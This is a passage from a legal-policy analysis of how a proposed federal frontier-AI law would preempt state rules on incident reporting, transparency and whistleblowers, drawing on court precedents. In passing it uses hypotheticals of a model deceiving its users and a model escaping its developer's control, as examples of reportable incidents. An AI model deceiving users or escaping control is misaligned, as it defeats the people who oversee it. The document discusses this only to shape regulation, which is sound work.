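A floor protects stricter state rules only from preemption by the statute that contains it. In 2003, California passed a financial privacy law that restricted, among other things, what banks could share with their affiliates. The federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act had a floor, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act, another federal statute, contains a ceiling on state rules about affiliate sharing. In *American Bankers Association v. Gould* (2005), a federal appeals court held that this ceiling displaced part of the California law. Similarly, if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act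 with a floor and a second AI bill with a ceiling, the ceiling could still displace a stricter state rule.

Both privacy statutes displace a weaker state law only if it conflicts with federal law. The floor in Trahan's summary, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would displace weaker state laws whether or not they conflict. California's 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents would survive under a clause like HIPAA's, because a developer that reports to both governments within 72 hours complies with both laws. It would probably be preempted under a clause that displaces all weaker rules. The November floor could therefore displace more state law than either privacy statute, unless the bill text also requires a conflict.

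### Why reporting duties are harder to compare

The lower of two limits on the same pollutant is stricter. Privacy rules are more complicated, but they protect an identifiable person, and HIPAA's drafters could usually tell what would give that person more privacy.

An incident-reporting rule has to settle who reports, which events count, when the report is due, what it contains, who receives it and who else may read it. A state can be stricter on some of these and more lenient on others. CSIS notes that states disagree on key definitions and questions of scope. Rules that differ in these ways are especially hard to rank by strictness. For example, neither of two laws would be clearly stricter if one counted every theft of model weights as an incident, while the other counted only thefts that cause injury but added every case in which a model deceives its users.

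Requiring more reporting does not always protect the public better. Under a one-hour deadline, people report before they know what happened. A duty to report every minor malfunction could make the few important reports hard to find. Publishing reports in full informs the public but may also give attackers useful information.

The comparison also depends on whether the state report counts as a benefit in itself. Compared directly, California's rule looks weaker than the federal one because it allows 15 days instead of three. But developers would have to file the federal report either way, and adding a later report to California gives the public a little more protection because another office can act on the information. On that view, nearly every state reporting rule is "more protective", and the floor would displace almost nothing.

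A court would probably resist this reading because it would leave the words about weaker laws with almost no effect. The wording is still ambiguous, though, and Congress could fix that by saying whether an additional recipient counts as protection.

### Three comparisons

Courts could compare state and federal law in two main ways. Under a provision-by-provision test, they would compare each state requirement with the federal requirement on the same subject. Under a whole-statute test, they would decide whether the state law overall protects the public more than the federal law does. HIPAA uses the first test, but courts could read the phrase "more protective state laws" to mean either.

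The examples below assume that Congress enacts the July text but replaces the original preemption clause with a floor. The state laws in them are hypothetical.

A state might require a slower but fuller report than the federal law does. For example, the federal law might require a report within 72 hours, while the state allows 15 days but also requires the developer to explain the cause of the incident, list the affected model versions and describe what it has done to prevent a repeat.

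A provision-by-provision test would keep the state's contents rule, which is stronger, and preempt its deadline, which is weaker. Developers would then have to explain the cause but would have no deadline for doing so. A court might apply the federal deadline, but developers would then have to explain a complicated failure in three days, which neither legislature required. Keeping the state's 15-day deadline for the additional contents would be more sensible, because federal law sets no deadline for those. Developers would then send a short report to the Under Secretary within three days and a full one to the state within 15.

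A whole-statute test would keep or displace the state law as a unit, so the 15-day deadline would survive if the court thought the rest of the law was strong. Otherwise, the state would lose both the deadline and the fuller contents it requires, even though federal law had nothing to replace those contents.

California's actual rule is in a weaker position than this hypothetical one because it has the slower deadline without the fuller contents. The state legislature could respond by requiring reports within 71 hours, which would plainly be stricter than the federal deadline but would do very little for public safety.

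A state could set a lower threshold than the federal statute but impose lighter duties. It might cover every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the federal threshold, and require only a short annual statement on safety, with no framework or audit.

Which rule is stricter can depend on how much compute a developer's largest model used. A developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^25 operations has no duties under federal law, so the state law is clearly more protective. A developer at 2 × 10^26 operations does have federal duties, and the statement the state requires may be weaker than those. A provision-by-provision test could let the state enforce its rule against the first developer but not the second.

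A whole-statute test requires one answer for the entire state law. If the court decided that the law's light duties outweighed its wide coverage, the law would be preempted for both companies, and the smaller developer would not have to tell either government anything about its safety practices.

The state and federal definitions of a "large" developer already raise this problem, since each covers some companies that the other leaves out.

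Thresholds in different units are even harder to compare. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices, if they also earn enough revenue. Suppose a state used the same cost figure to decide who must report, while the federal threshold was 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 69 million hours to reach the federal threshold. If cloud companies charge $2 an hour for the chip, that costs about $139 million and the state's threshold is lower than the federal one, but if the price drops to $1, it costs about $69 million and the state's threshold is higher. A drop in cloud prices could make the state law go from more protective than the federal one to less protective without any amendment.

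The federal law requires developers to file a confidential incident report within 72 hours. A state instead requires them to publish a redacted account of each incident within 30 days, without filing anything with a state office.

Under a provision-by-provision test, the result depends on which federal provision the court compares with the state rule. The July text does not require developers to publish incident reports, so the court could find that the state rule has no federal counterpart, in which case it stands. If the court instead compares the state rule with the confidential federal report, it has to decide whether openness or secrecy protects the public better. HIPAA does not settle that question, because under it the more secretive rule is stricter when a hospital shares records with outsiders, but the more open rule is stricter when patients ask for their own.

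The state would probably do worse under a whole-statute test because its law sets a later deadline and does not require a separate report to officials. A court could easily conclude that the law's publication requirement does not make up for these two weaknesses, and the public would then lose its only account of the incident.

A floor does not necessarily rule out conflict preemption. Even if the state rule passed the floor's test, a developer could argue that publication undermined the confidentiality Congress had promised.

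| State rule | Provision-by-provision test | Whole-statute test |
|---|---|---|
| 15-day report with fuller contents | Contents stand; the deadline falls, or applies only to the additional contents | The whole rule stands or falls with the rest of the state law |
| 10^25 threshold with a short annual statement | Stands for developers below the federal threshold; may fall for those above it | One answer for all; if the law falls, developers below 10^26 owe no statement |
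| Public account within 30 days, with no filing | Stands if federal law has no counterpart; otherwise uncertain | Probably falls |

The provision-by-provision test suits reporting duties better because it keeps state requirements that add something and removes only those that federal law already covers. Its main drawback is that developers may face the strictest part of every law at once, a combination no legislature considered as a whole. The whole-statute test avoids this but lets states protect a poor rule by passing it together with a good one. It also requires judges to weigh audits against deadlines and whistleblower rights without a common measure.

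### Who should make the decision?

In practice, the developer is the first to decide which rule is stricter. If its lawyers think California's incident rule is weaker than the federal one and no longer binds the company, it can stop filing and risk a penalty of up to $1 million, or send California a copy of the report it has already written for the Under Secretary. Most companies would send the copy. If only courts can apply the floor, weak state rules may remain in effect for years because nobody finds them worth challenging. Expensive rules, such as audits, are more likely to end up in court.

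An agency could settle these disputes sooner. The obvious choice is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would already understand the federal duties. But the Under Secretary would also write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and so would both set the federal floor and judge which state laws met it. According to the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write those requirements. Until they exist, nobody can say whether New York's demand for a detailed framework exceeds them.

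States would have good reason to distrust this arrangement under the present administration. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the president has already set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. A later administration might favor the states just as strongly.

Congress could let the Under Secretary make the first decision and courts review it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves and not defer to an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous. It also said that judges must respect a statute that validly gives a decision to an agency. Congress would therefore have to specify in the floor statute how much weight the Under Secretary's decision carries. Otherwise, a developer that disliked the decision could ask a court to decide the question anew.

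### Would a floor leave the patchwork in place?

The technology industry's main objection is that a floor preserves the state rules that companies find most burdensome. A developer that complies with a strict federal law will usually satisfy a weaker state rule with little extra work, so removing the weaker rule saves it only some paperwork. The stricter rules, which require new work, all survive, and states can add more.

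Broadband Breakfast raises the question of whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of state rules they have now. At the December panel in Washington, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA worried that states would define AI products differently, Keith reports. A floor does not solve that problem, because two states can both exceed the federal standard while using incompatible definitions.

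Alan Butler, the privacy advocate on the panel, replied that a strong enough federal law could become the common standard. States would then have few reasons to go beyond it.

The July text already does part of this, since its audit duty and its definition of an incident are broader than California's and New York's. To match the states on most other points, Congress would need to add whistleblower protections, a broader ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, and the parts of Illinois's audit that the federal audit omits. These are not large changes to a bill of this kind.

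A strong floor would also displace more state law than its supporters may expect. If Doug Fiefia reintroduces his Utah bill with the 15-day incident deadline that Broadband Breakfast describes, a 72-hour federal floor would probably displace that deadline. The bill's requirement for a public safety plan would remain in force only if it were stricter than the federal framework.

But Butler's reply assumes that states exceed federal standards because those standards are too low. Some states have other reasons. They may doubt that the federal office will enforce its rules, or want to receive reports themselves, and a stricter federal deadline addresses neither concern. Federal standards also become outdated. The federal minimum wage, for example, has not risen since 2009, and about 30 states now require employers to pay more. A frontier AI law that matched the best state rules in 2027 could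 fall behind them much faster.

A federal floor is therefore a poor way to achieve complete uniformity. It is better at ensuring that every developer above the threshold meets a decent minimum, including in the many states that have passed no frontier law. It may also produce a common standard, depending on how good the minimum is and how often the federal government updates it.

### Wording for a floor

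A workable clause could read as follows:

> (1) No State may enforce a requirement on a frontier developer concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside review or incident reporting if the requirement gives the public less protection than the corresponding requirement of this Act. (2) A State requirement does not give less protection merely because it requires a report to a State office or duplicates a requirement of this Act. (3) A court or the Under Secretary shall compare each State requirement separately, together with the deadlines, definitions and exceptions that apply to it. (4) A State or a frontier developer may ask the Under Secretary to determine whether paragraph (1) applies. The Under Secretary shall answer within 90 days, and a court shall review the answer without deference. (5) A State requirement remains enforceable until the Under Secretary or a court determines that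 paragraph (1) applies.

"Less protection" in paragraph (1) favors the states more than Trahan's "more protective" would, because it lets a state rule that equals the federal one stand and puts the burden on whoever wants to displace the state rule. But "protection" is still vague, since the clause does not specify whether speed matters more than detail or openness more than security. Congress could add a list like HIPAA's, under which an earlier deadline or a wider definition of an incident always counts as greater protection. The list would make most cases easier to decide, but it would also let some bad rules stand, such as a one-hour deadline.

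The phrase "corresponding requirement" protects state duties that have no federal equivalent. Developers would argue about how closely two duties must match. A state rule that requires publication of incident reports might correspond to the confidential federal report, to the federal duty to publish information about new models, or to neither.

Paragraph (2) settles whether a second recipient makes a state rule weaker, and it saves laws that copy the federal text. Industry would dislike this paragraph most, because under it companies may have to send the same report to many states. The word "merely" could also cause trouble, because a developer could argue that duplication plus a small additional burden is enough to displace the rule.

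The instruction in paragraph (3) to compare requirements "separately, together with" their deadlines is a compromise. It stops a court from striking out a deadline and leaving the rest of the duty without one. But it recreates the whole-statute problem on a smaller scale in the example of the slower but fuller report, because the court must still weigh the 15 days against the additional contents. Congress could avoid this by letting the state keep its own deadline for any information that federal law does not require.

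Paragraph (4) sets no consequence if the Under Secretary misses the 90-day limit. A petitioner can usually ask a court to order a decision after a missed deadline like this, but the lawsuit can take longer than the decision itself. Review "without deference" protects the states from a hostile Under Secretary, but it makes the agency's answer less useful to a developer that wants certainty.

Paragraph (5) keeps state rules in force while the dispute continues. A developer sued by a state could still raise paragraph (1) as a defence, but it would risk penalties for every report it had failed to send before the court ruled. That risk favours the states even when their rule is weaker. Reversing the presumption would be worse for the public, because a developer could then ignore a stricter state rule by claiming it was weaker.

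## What does a savings clause protect, and when do courts read past it?

A savings clause keeps a state rule in force because of its subject, regardless of how strict it is, while a floor keeps only rules that are strict enough. Section 9(c) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text, names four kinds of state law that the preemption clause in section 9(b) does not affect. Trahan's November summary describes a change that would turn section 9(b) into a floor, but the full text of that version is not available here, so the July list remains the only one in bill language.

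The savings clause matters only for state laws that section 9(b) would otherwise bar. Section 9(b) covers new substantive obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside review and incident reporting, so a state law on any other subject stands even without the savings clause.

Section 9(c) also protects the listed state powers only from section 9 itself, because it provides that nothing "in this section" affects them. Negligence law is on the list, but section 5 of the House of Representatives text can still displace it. Section 5 makes federally licensed verifiers immune from state lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they assessed. Victims keep only a federal claim for death or serious injury, and they must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

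### The four kinds of law on the list

The first item protects "generally applicable" laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". The ordinary law of negligence, fraud and contract qualifies, and so do many reporting laws. If thieves copy a model together with its users' chat logs, state data-breach law may require the developer to notify the users and the state's attorney general. Section 9(b) might otherwise cover the notice to the attorney general, because the theft is a security incident involving an AI model. The first item saves it because the breach law applies to companies of every kind. If the state added extra duties for AI developers, those duties would probably not be protected.

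The second item lets states regulate the "use or deployment" of AI systems by deployers and users, including through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws. A proviso bars these laws from placing substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists this item in its summary of the July text but omits the proviso.

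Suppose a state requires hospitals to report any injury involving AI diagnostic software, retest the software and submit the results. A hospital that bought its software is solely a deployer, so section 9(b) does not apply to it. A hospital that trained its own model is a developer, and the injury is arguably a "safety incident". The second item probably protects the duty to report the injury, because that duty concerns how the hospital used the software. But the retesting duty concerns "evaluation", so the proviso removes its protection. Two hospitals with identical accidents could therefore have different duties.

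Broadband Breakfast asks whether the protection for privacy and civil rights laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. A broad reading would not matter for most of these laws, because incident reporting is the only covered subject that extends beyond catastrophic risk.

"Release" is the least clear word in the proviso. The Act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, which is what most people mean by releasing it. A developer could describe many state rules on deployment as rules on release, and the item would then protect very little that affects developers.

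The third item covers laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms from the use of AI systems. It mentions sexually explicit content, self-harm, exploitation, age verification and parental controls, and it has no proviso. A state could therefore require a developer to report every case in which its chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, even though a similar rule for adults might be preempted. The word "specifically" should stop a state from presenting a general law on catastrophic risk as child protection just because children would be among the victims of a disaster.

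The fourth item protects rules on the "procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". California could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to send it incident reports about that model. Its position would be weaker if it also demanded reports on models it had not bought. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court held that federal labour law preempted a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken that law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate. The item mentions only state governments, although the clause's opening words include cities and counties. A city's purchasing rules might still survive on the ground that choosing a supplier imposes no obligation on anyone.

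### How the June draft differed

The broader ban in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. It had only two exceptions, one for generally applicable laws and one for activities after deployment. As Bullock quotes the text, "development" included choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it met the developer's safety thresholds for deployment.

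Bullock doubts that courts would have let states avoid the ban by wording their laws carefully. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email, preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate certain email, so a court looks at what the state law covers on its face. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" might instead have led courts to look at a law's practical effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, Bullock thinks the draft might have preempted child safety laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act if chatbot companies could comply only by retraining their models.

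The July text removes most of that risk, mainly by narrowing the ban. Texas, for example, prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have preempted this rule. The July text would not, because the rule requires no disclosure, outside review or incident report. The third item of section 9(c) gives Texas a second defence.

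However, the longer list has a drawback, because courts sometimes infer that when a legislature names several exceptions, it meant to exclude others. Section 9(c) does not mention whistleblowers or training data, so a court could decide that it does not protect state laws on those subjects.

### Implied preemption despite a savings clause

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is the main reason a savings clause may protect less than its words suggest. Alexis Geier was badly hurt in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for negligent design.

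The federal motor vehicle safety statute barred state safety standards that differed from the federal ones. It also had a savings clause, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". The Court agreed that the savings clause kept Geier's suit outside the express ban. It then held, by five votes to four, that the suit was impliedly preempted.

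The Department of Transportation had required automatic protection, such as airbags or self-fastening belts, in only some 1987-model cars. It wanted manufacturers to try several devices and introduce them gradually, partly because the public might resist a sudden change. A state-law duty to fit airbags would have defeated that plan. The four dissenters objected that the department had never said in a regulation that it meant to displace lawsuits based on such a duty.

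The Court later limited *Geier*. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain rear seats. The Court allowed a suit over a lap belt to go ahead because preserving that choice was not a significant federal objective. So a federal rule that merely permits something does not stop a state from prohibiting it. The developer would need to show that the federal government wanted the choice to remain open, and why.

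A court may also confine a savings clause to the part of the statute where it appears. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Washington State adopted its own rules for oil tankers, covering crew training, navigation and accident reporting. In *United States v. Locke*, the state relied on savings clauses in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 that preserved state power to impose additional requirements concerning oil spills. The Supreme Court read the clauses as limited mainly to liability and compensation, the subjects of the title that contained them, and held that other federal law preempted several of the tanker rules. The accident reporting rule was among those preempted, because the Court concluded that Congress had intended the Coast Guard's reporting rules to be the only ones on the subject.

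*Locke* is an unfavorable precedent for a state that wants its own incident reports, even though AI has no history of federal regulation comparable to shipping's. The Court confined the savings clause in *Locke* although it began "Nothing in this Act". Section 9(c) starts with narrower words, so a developer would not have to persuade a court to confine it.

### When matching state duties survive

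Another line of cases concerns federal statutes that bar state requirements "in addition to" or "different from" the federal ones. Section 9(b) uses neither phrase, so these cases apply to it only by analogy. The analogy is closest if courts read "new" to mean a duty that federal law does not impose. The cases are still useful for deciding whether a jury verdict counts as a state requirement and how specific a federal decision must be before it displaces a state requirement.

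In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a pacemaker that had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the device onto the market because it was substantially equivalent to an older one. Such reviews averaged about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full safety review. The Supreme Court held that federal law did not preempt her claims. The FDA had made no decision about the safety of the pacemaker's design, and Florida could award damages for breach of a duty that matched a federal one.

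*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) applied the same statute to a balloon catheter that had been through the full review and later burst in a patient's artery. The Court held that the approval imposed federal requirements specific to that catheter. A jury that found the design negligent would in effect be requiring a different design, so the patient's main claims failed. States could still allow damages when a manufacturer broke the federal rules.

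*Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) came between those decisions. Texas peanut farmers said that a weedkiller had ruined their crops, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts grew. Federal pesticide law bars state labelling requirements that add to or differ from its own. The Court held that this bar did not affect the claims that the product was badly designed or that the company had broken its express promise, because neither claim imposed a labelling requirement. Claims about the label itself could survive if they were "parallel" to the federal ban on misbranding. The National Agricultural Law Center explains that a claim is parallel if breaking the state rule would also break the federal one.

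The U.S. Supreme Court made the test harder to meet in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because the weedkiller Roundup carried no cancer warning. He argued that the state and federal duties matched because both required adequate warnings. The Court, by seven votes to two, said this compared them at "far too high a level of generality". The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto had to use the approved label.

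Justice Jackson thought the state claim was equivalent to the federal misbranding ban. She wrote in dissent that the majority had departed from the near-unanimous view of other courts, according to Coastal Review's *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case* (2026). The law firm Dechert expects the ruling to affect other products under similar statutes, including cosmetics and over-the-counter medicines.

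Frontier AI under the July text is closer to *Lohr* than to *Riegel* or *Durnell*, because no federal official would approve a developer's safety framework, its public reports or the release of a model. The Under Secretary would only set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the verifiers would be private organizations. If Congress later required a federal licence for each model, developers would have a much stronger argument that a state jury could not second-guess the federal decision.

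### A negligence suit over a model's release

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model after six days of safety testing, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Injured patients sue, arguing that a careful developer would have tested longer.

Section 9(b) does not bar this claim, because a duty to test is not a duty to disclose, report or hire an outsider. But the patients might also argue that the developer should have published its test results or used independent testers. Those duties fall within the covered subjects, and *Riegel* suggests that a jury's finding can count as an "other requirement".

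The patients would then rely on the first item in section 9(c). The developer could answer that although negligence law is general, a verdict requiring 30 days of tests for frontier models targets AI developers. *Durnell* gives this argument some support because the Court looked at what the verdict would make the company do. But the patients have the better argument, because the statute in *Durnell* had no exception for general laws. If applying negligence law to an AI developer counted as "targeting" it, the exception in section 9(c) would be useless in the cases where states need it.

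The developer's remaining argument is implied preemption. The Act's standard for safeguards is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a licensed verifier might have found that this model met it. A verdict for the patients would then contradict that finding. This conflict is still much weaker than the one in *Geier*, because a private verifier's opinion is not a federal policy. The Act also gives verifiers, but not developers, immunity from state lawsuits, which suggests that Congress expected people to sue developers.

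The argument for preemption would be stronger if the Under Secretary deliberately let developers choose among several testing methods to learn which worked best. A verdict requiring one method would then interfere with a federal experiment, much like the one in *Geier*.

The outcome of this case depends on the phrases "do not target" and "in this section". Congress could replace the first with "apply to persons other than artificial intelligence developers", so that the court would look at whom the law covers rather than at the verdict. Replacing "this section" with "this Act" would help, though *Geier* shows that even a broad savings clause may not prevent implied preemption. A clearer sentence would be: "This Act displaces a State common-law claim only if the developer could not comply with both this Act and the State duty." The verifiers' immunity would need its own exception.

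Developers would object that this exposes them to a different standard of care in every state, even if they meet every federal requirement. Congress could reasonably respond by treating compliance as evidence of due care but not as a complete defence. The July text leaves that choice to judges.

### SB 53's whistleblower protection

None of the four items protects SB 53's whistleblower rules. The rules target AI developers, so they are not generally applicable, and they do not concern deployers, children or state purchasing. They will probably survive only because the covered subjects concern disclosures and reports "by a developer", not by its employees.

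The rules are more vulnerable where they require a large developer to send monthly updates on its investigation to an employee who raises a concern. These updates are arguably disclosures by a developer to an "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risk, which fits the definition of the transparency subject. A court might find it odd to treat an internal message as public transparency, but the definition is not limited to public statements.

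If SB 53's whistleblower protection were preempted, California employees would still have the state's general whistleblower law, which the first item saves. That law protects people who report violations of law, so an engineer who warned officials about a dangerous but legal training run might have no protection. Bullock made the same criticism of the June draft. The draft's whistleblower section covered employees and independent contractors, but only if they reported violations of federal law on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, so preempting the state rules would leave a larger gap.

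The answer depends on the words "by a developer" and "other person". Congress could settle it by adding a fifth item that protects state laws "on retaliation against, or communication with, employees and contractors who report a risk or violation". It would be hard to argue that such laws interfere with the federal scheme, because a federal office that depends on developers' own reports has good reason to want another source of information.

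### A consumer-protection suit over a false safety statement

Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", although its own tests showed that it could. A state attorney general sues under a general law against deceptive advertising.

The phrase "consumer protection" appears in the second item, but that item concerns deployers and users. The state would do better to rely on the first item, because the deception law covers every business that advertises. The state could also argue that the suit imposes no duty to disclose, since the developer can comply by saying nothing about weapons. Similarly, the weedkiller company in *Bates* remained bound by its express promises because the state had not required it to make them.

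The developer would point to the Act's narrower rule on false statements, which covers only knowing falsehoods in the reports on new models and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Many state deception laws do not require proof that the company knew its statement was false. The federal rule does not apply to advertisements, and a court would probably not infer that Congress wanted false advertising to go unpunished.

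A statement in the federally required report is a harder case. The developer could argue that Congress had struck a balance between candour and the fear of lawsuits that stricter state liability would upset. The Under Secretary may prescribe formats for these reports. If the regulations required particular wording, a state suit over that wording would look much more like *Durnell*. Without such a rule, the state has the stronger argument, because nobody in the federal government has approved the statement.

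SB 53's own ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to preemption than the general law. The ban targets frontier developers, so the first item does not apply, and a developer could argue that it is a substantive obligation "with respect to" risk disclosures. If the ban were preempted, consumer law might not cover statements made outside ordinary commerce, such as a misleading answer to a journalist.

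Congress could remove the doubt by adding to the first item the words "including laws against false or deceptive statements, as applied to statements by artificial intelligence developers about safety". It could also add a sentence extending this to statements in federal reports, except where a federal rule required the wording.

### California's training-data disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Among other things, a summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information.

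The savings clause does not protect California's AB 2013 either. The law targets developers and imposes a duty concerning training, so it fails both the first item and the proviso in the second. It is still safer under the July text than under the June draft, because section 9(a) now covers a disclosure about a model's training only where it "relates to" the assessment, monitoring, communication or mitigation of catastrophic risks, whereas AB 2013 mainly serves people who want to know whether a company used their books, pictures or personal data.

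A developer could still argue that part of the law is preempted. A summary revealing that a frontier model had trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses would help biosecurity experts assess catastrophic risk, and courts have read "relates to" broadly in other preemption statutes. Under a broad reading, the same California form could be valid for a music generator and partly invalid for a frontier model.

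This reading goes too far because almost any fact about a frontier model might help someone assess its dangers, so the words that limit the transparency subject would have little effect. A court could avoid this problem more easily if Congress replaced "relates to" with "is required for the purpose of". California could then keep AB 2013 as a law on copyright and privacy, but the federal ban would still cover a new state law requiring lists of virus data to prevent bioterrorism.

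The change would make the legislature's purpose more important, and a state might disguise a safety rule as a copyright rule. Congress could reduce that risk by expressly protecting disclosures about "the sources, ownership, licensing and personal content of training data". This would cover the core of AB 2013, but protection for the other disclosures it requires, such as the number of data points and the dates of collection, would still depend on the general test.

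## Can federal law absorb state duties instead of abolishing them?

Congress can copy a state duty into federal law and leave the state no role in it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have "federalized" the three state frontier laws, and that critics saw little difference between this and eliminating them. The critics had a point, because the draft did not carry over every state duty. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that it left out the ownership statements that large developers must file with New York and Illinois, so that duty might have disappeared. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes a federal version of the statement, which developers would file with the Under Secretary.

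There are two ways to join the federal and state systems while keeping the states involved. A state can accept a federal report as compliance with its own rule (deemed compliance), or Congress can let willing states help run or enforce the federal programme. The state laws already provide for deemed compliance on incident reports, but the FRONTIER Act does not. The Act lets state attorneys general sue developers, but it has no procedure for a state to take over any of the Under Secretary's work.

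### When a federal report satisfies state law

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations designating a federal law, rule or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rule. According to the text reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, the federal requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document does not have to require reports to California. A developer that declares to the office that it will use the federal route then satisfies the state rule to the extent that it satisfies the federal one.

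The RAISE Act contains nearly the same clause, but the New York State Senate text, unlike California's, requires a developer that uses the federal option to send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal government. Illinois's SB 315 also counts compliance with a federal incident rule as compliance with its own.

In New York and California, the state office decides whether a federal rule is equivalent. The statutes use "may", so the office can refuse to designate a federal rule even when it matches the state rule. But the office must revoke a designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. A developer that chooses the federal rule can also return to the state rule later.

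The July text of the FRONTIER Act would meet both conditions fairly easily. Its deadline and its definition of an incident are at least as strict as either state's. A general federal rule on cyberattacks would have more trouble meeting them. It might require a company to report stolen model weights, but its drafters would have been thinking about hospitals and pipelines rather than catastrophic risk from AI.

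Later federal changes could undo the arrangement. If the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 would no longer owe a federal report but would still owe one to New York. If New York's office concluded that the federal rule was no longer equivalent, it would have to revoke the designation. Every developer would then owe New York a separate report, including the largest ones, whose federal duties had not changed.

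Deemed compliance also carries a risk for developers, because under the RAISE Act a failure to meet the designated federal standard counts as a violation of the state law. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone. The federal definition would cover this, but New York's normally would not. A developer that had chosen the federal route and failed to report the escape would arguably have broken New York law as well, and New York could seek its own penalty. Because the developer must still send New York a copy of its federal report, it would avoid little more than filling in a second form. Developers would gain more in California, where they could stop filing with the state altogether.

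The state clauses cover guidance documents as well as binding law, so California could designate a voluntary federal reporting standard before Congress passes a reporting statute. A developer could ignore the standard, but once it declared that it would comply, the state could enforce the standard against it.

The federal route covers only incident reports. A developer that used it would still have to publish a framework and model reports under state law and send the states its summaries of risk from internal use. SB 53's clause is therefore much narrower than the arrangement OpenAI had asked for. European rules do not qualify under it.

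Congress could reduce the duplication further with a single filing system. State financial regulators have run one, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, since 2008. A mortgage lender submits its information once, and each state keeps its own power to license. If the three states agreed to use the Under Secretary's format, a developer could write one incident report and send it to all four governments, and nobody would have to decide which rules were equivalent.

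Deemed compliance works only if the state duty is still in force. If section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 53's incident rule, there would be no California duty for the federal report to satisfy. New York's requirement that developers send it a copy of the federal report might be displaced along with its own incident rule, because sending a copy to a state is also reporting to a state. Congress could prevent this with one sentence: "A State may require a frontier developer to send it a copy of any report that this Act requires."

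### Congress can invite the states but cannot order them

Shared administration depends on the states' consent. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a federal computer system was ready. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress cannot order state or local officers to administer a federal programme, even when the task is temporary and fairly simple. Congress therefore could not order California's Office of Emergency Services to investigate incidents on behalf of the Under Secretary.

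But Congress can offer states a choice, a technique called conditional preemption. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 let each state regulate its own coal mines if its programme met federal standards. If a state declined, the federal government would regulate the mines. The Court upheld this in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) because no state had to spend money or pass a law. An AI version might read: "No State may enforce an incident-reporting duty on frontier developers unless the Under Secretary has approved the State's programme." An Under Secretary who dislikes state regulation could block state duties by withholding approval, but the Constitution would probably allow such a provision.

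Congress can also pay states to take part, as long as the offer is not coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not force states to expand Medicaid by threatening to take away their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. A grant to hire a few AI specialists would not raise that problem.

The *Printz* majority distinguished laws that only require states to give the federal government information, and did not decide whether those laws are valid. Congress might therefore be able to require California to forward the incident reports it receives, though making this a condition of a federal grant would be legally safer.

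### Workplaces, air and children's privacy

Of the three federal programmes that legislators most often have in mind, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives states the largest role. A state that wants to regulate workplace safety where a federal standard exists submits a plan to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary approves it if, among other things, the state's standards and enforcement will be "at least as effective" as the federal ones and the state has enough money and qualified staff. The federal government pays up to half the cost of running an approved plan. Twenty-one states, including California, and Puerto Rico have plans that cover private employers. New York and Illinois have plans only for state and local government workers.

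Under this system, an employer files one report instead of two. When a worker dies in a Los Angeles warehouse, for example, the employer reports the death to California's workplace safety agency, which handles the case instead of the federal agency.

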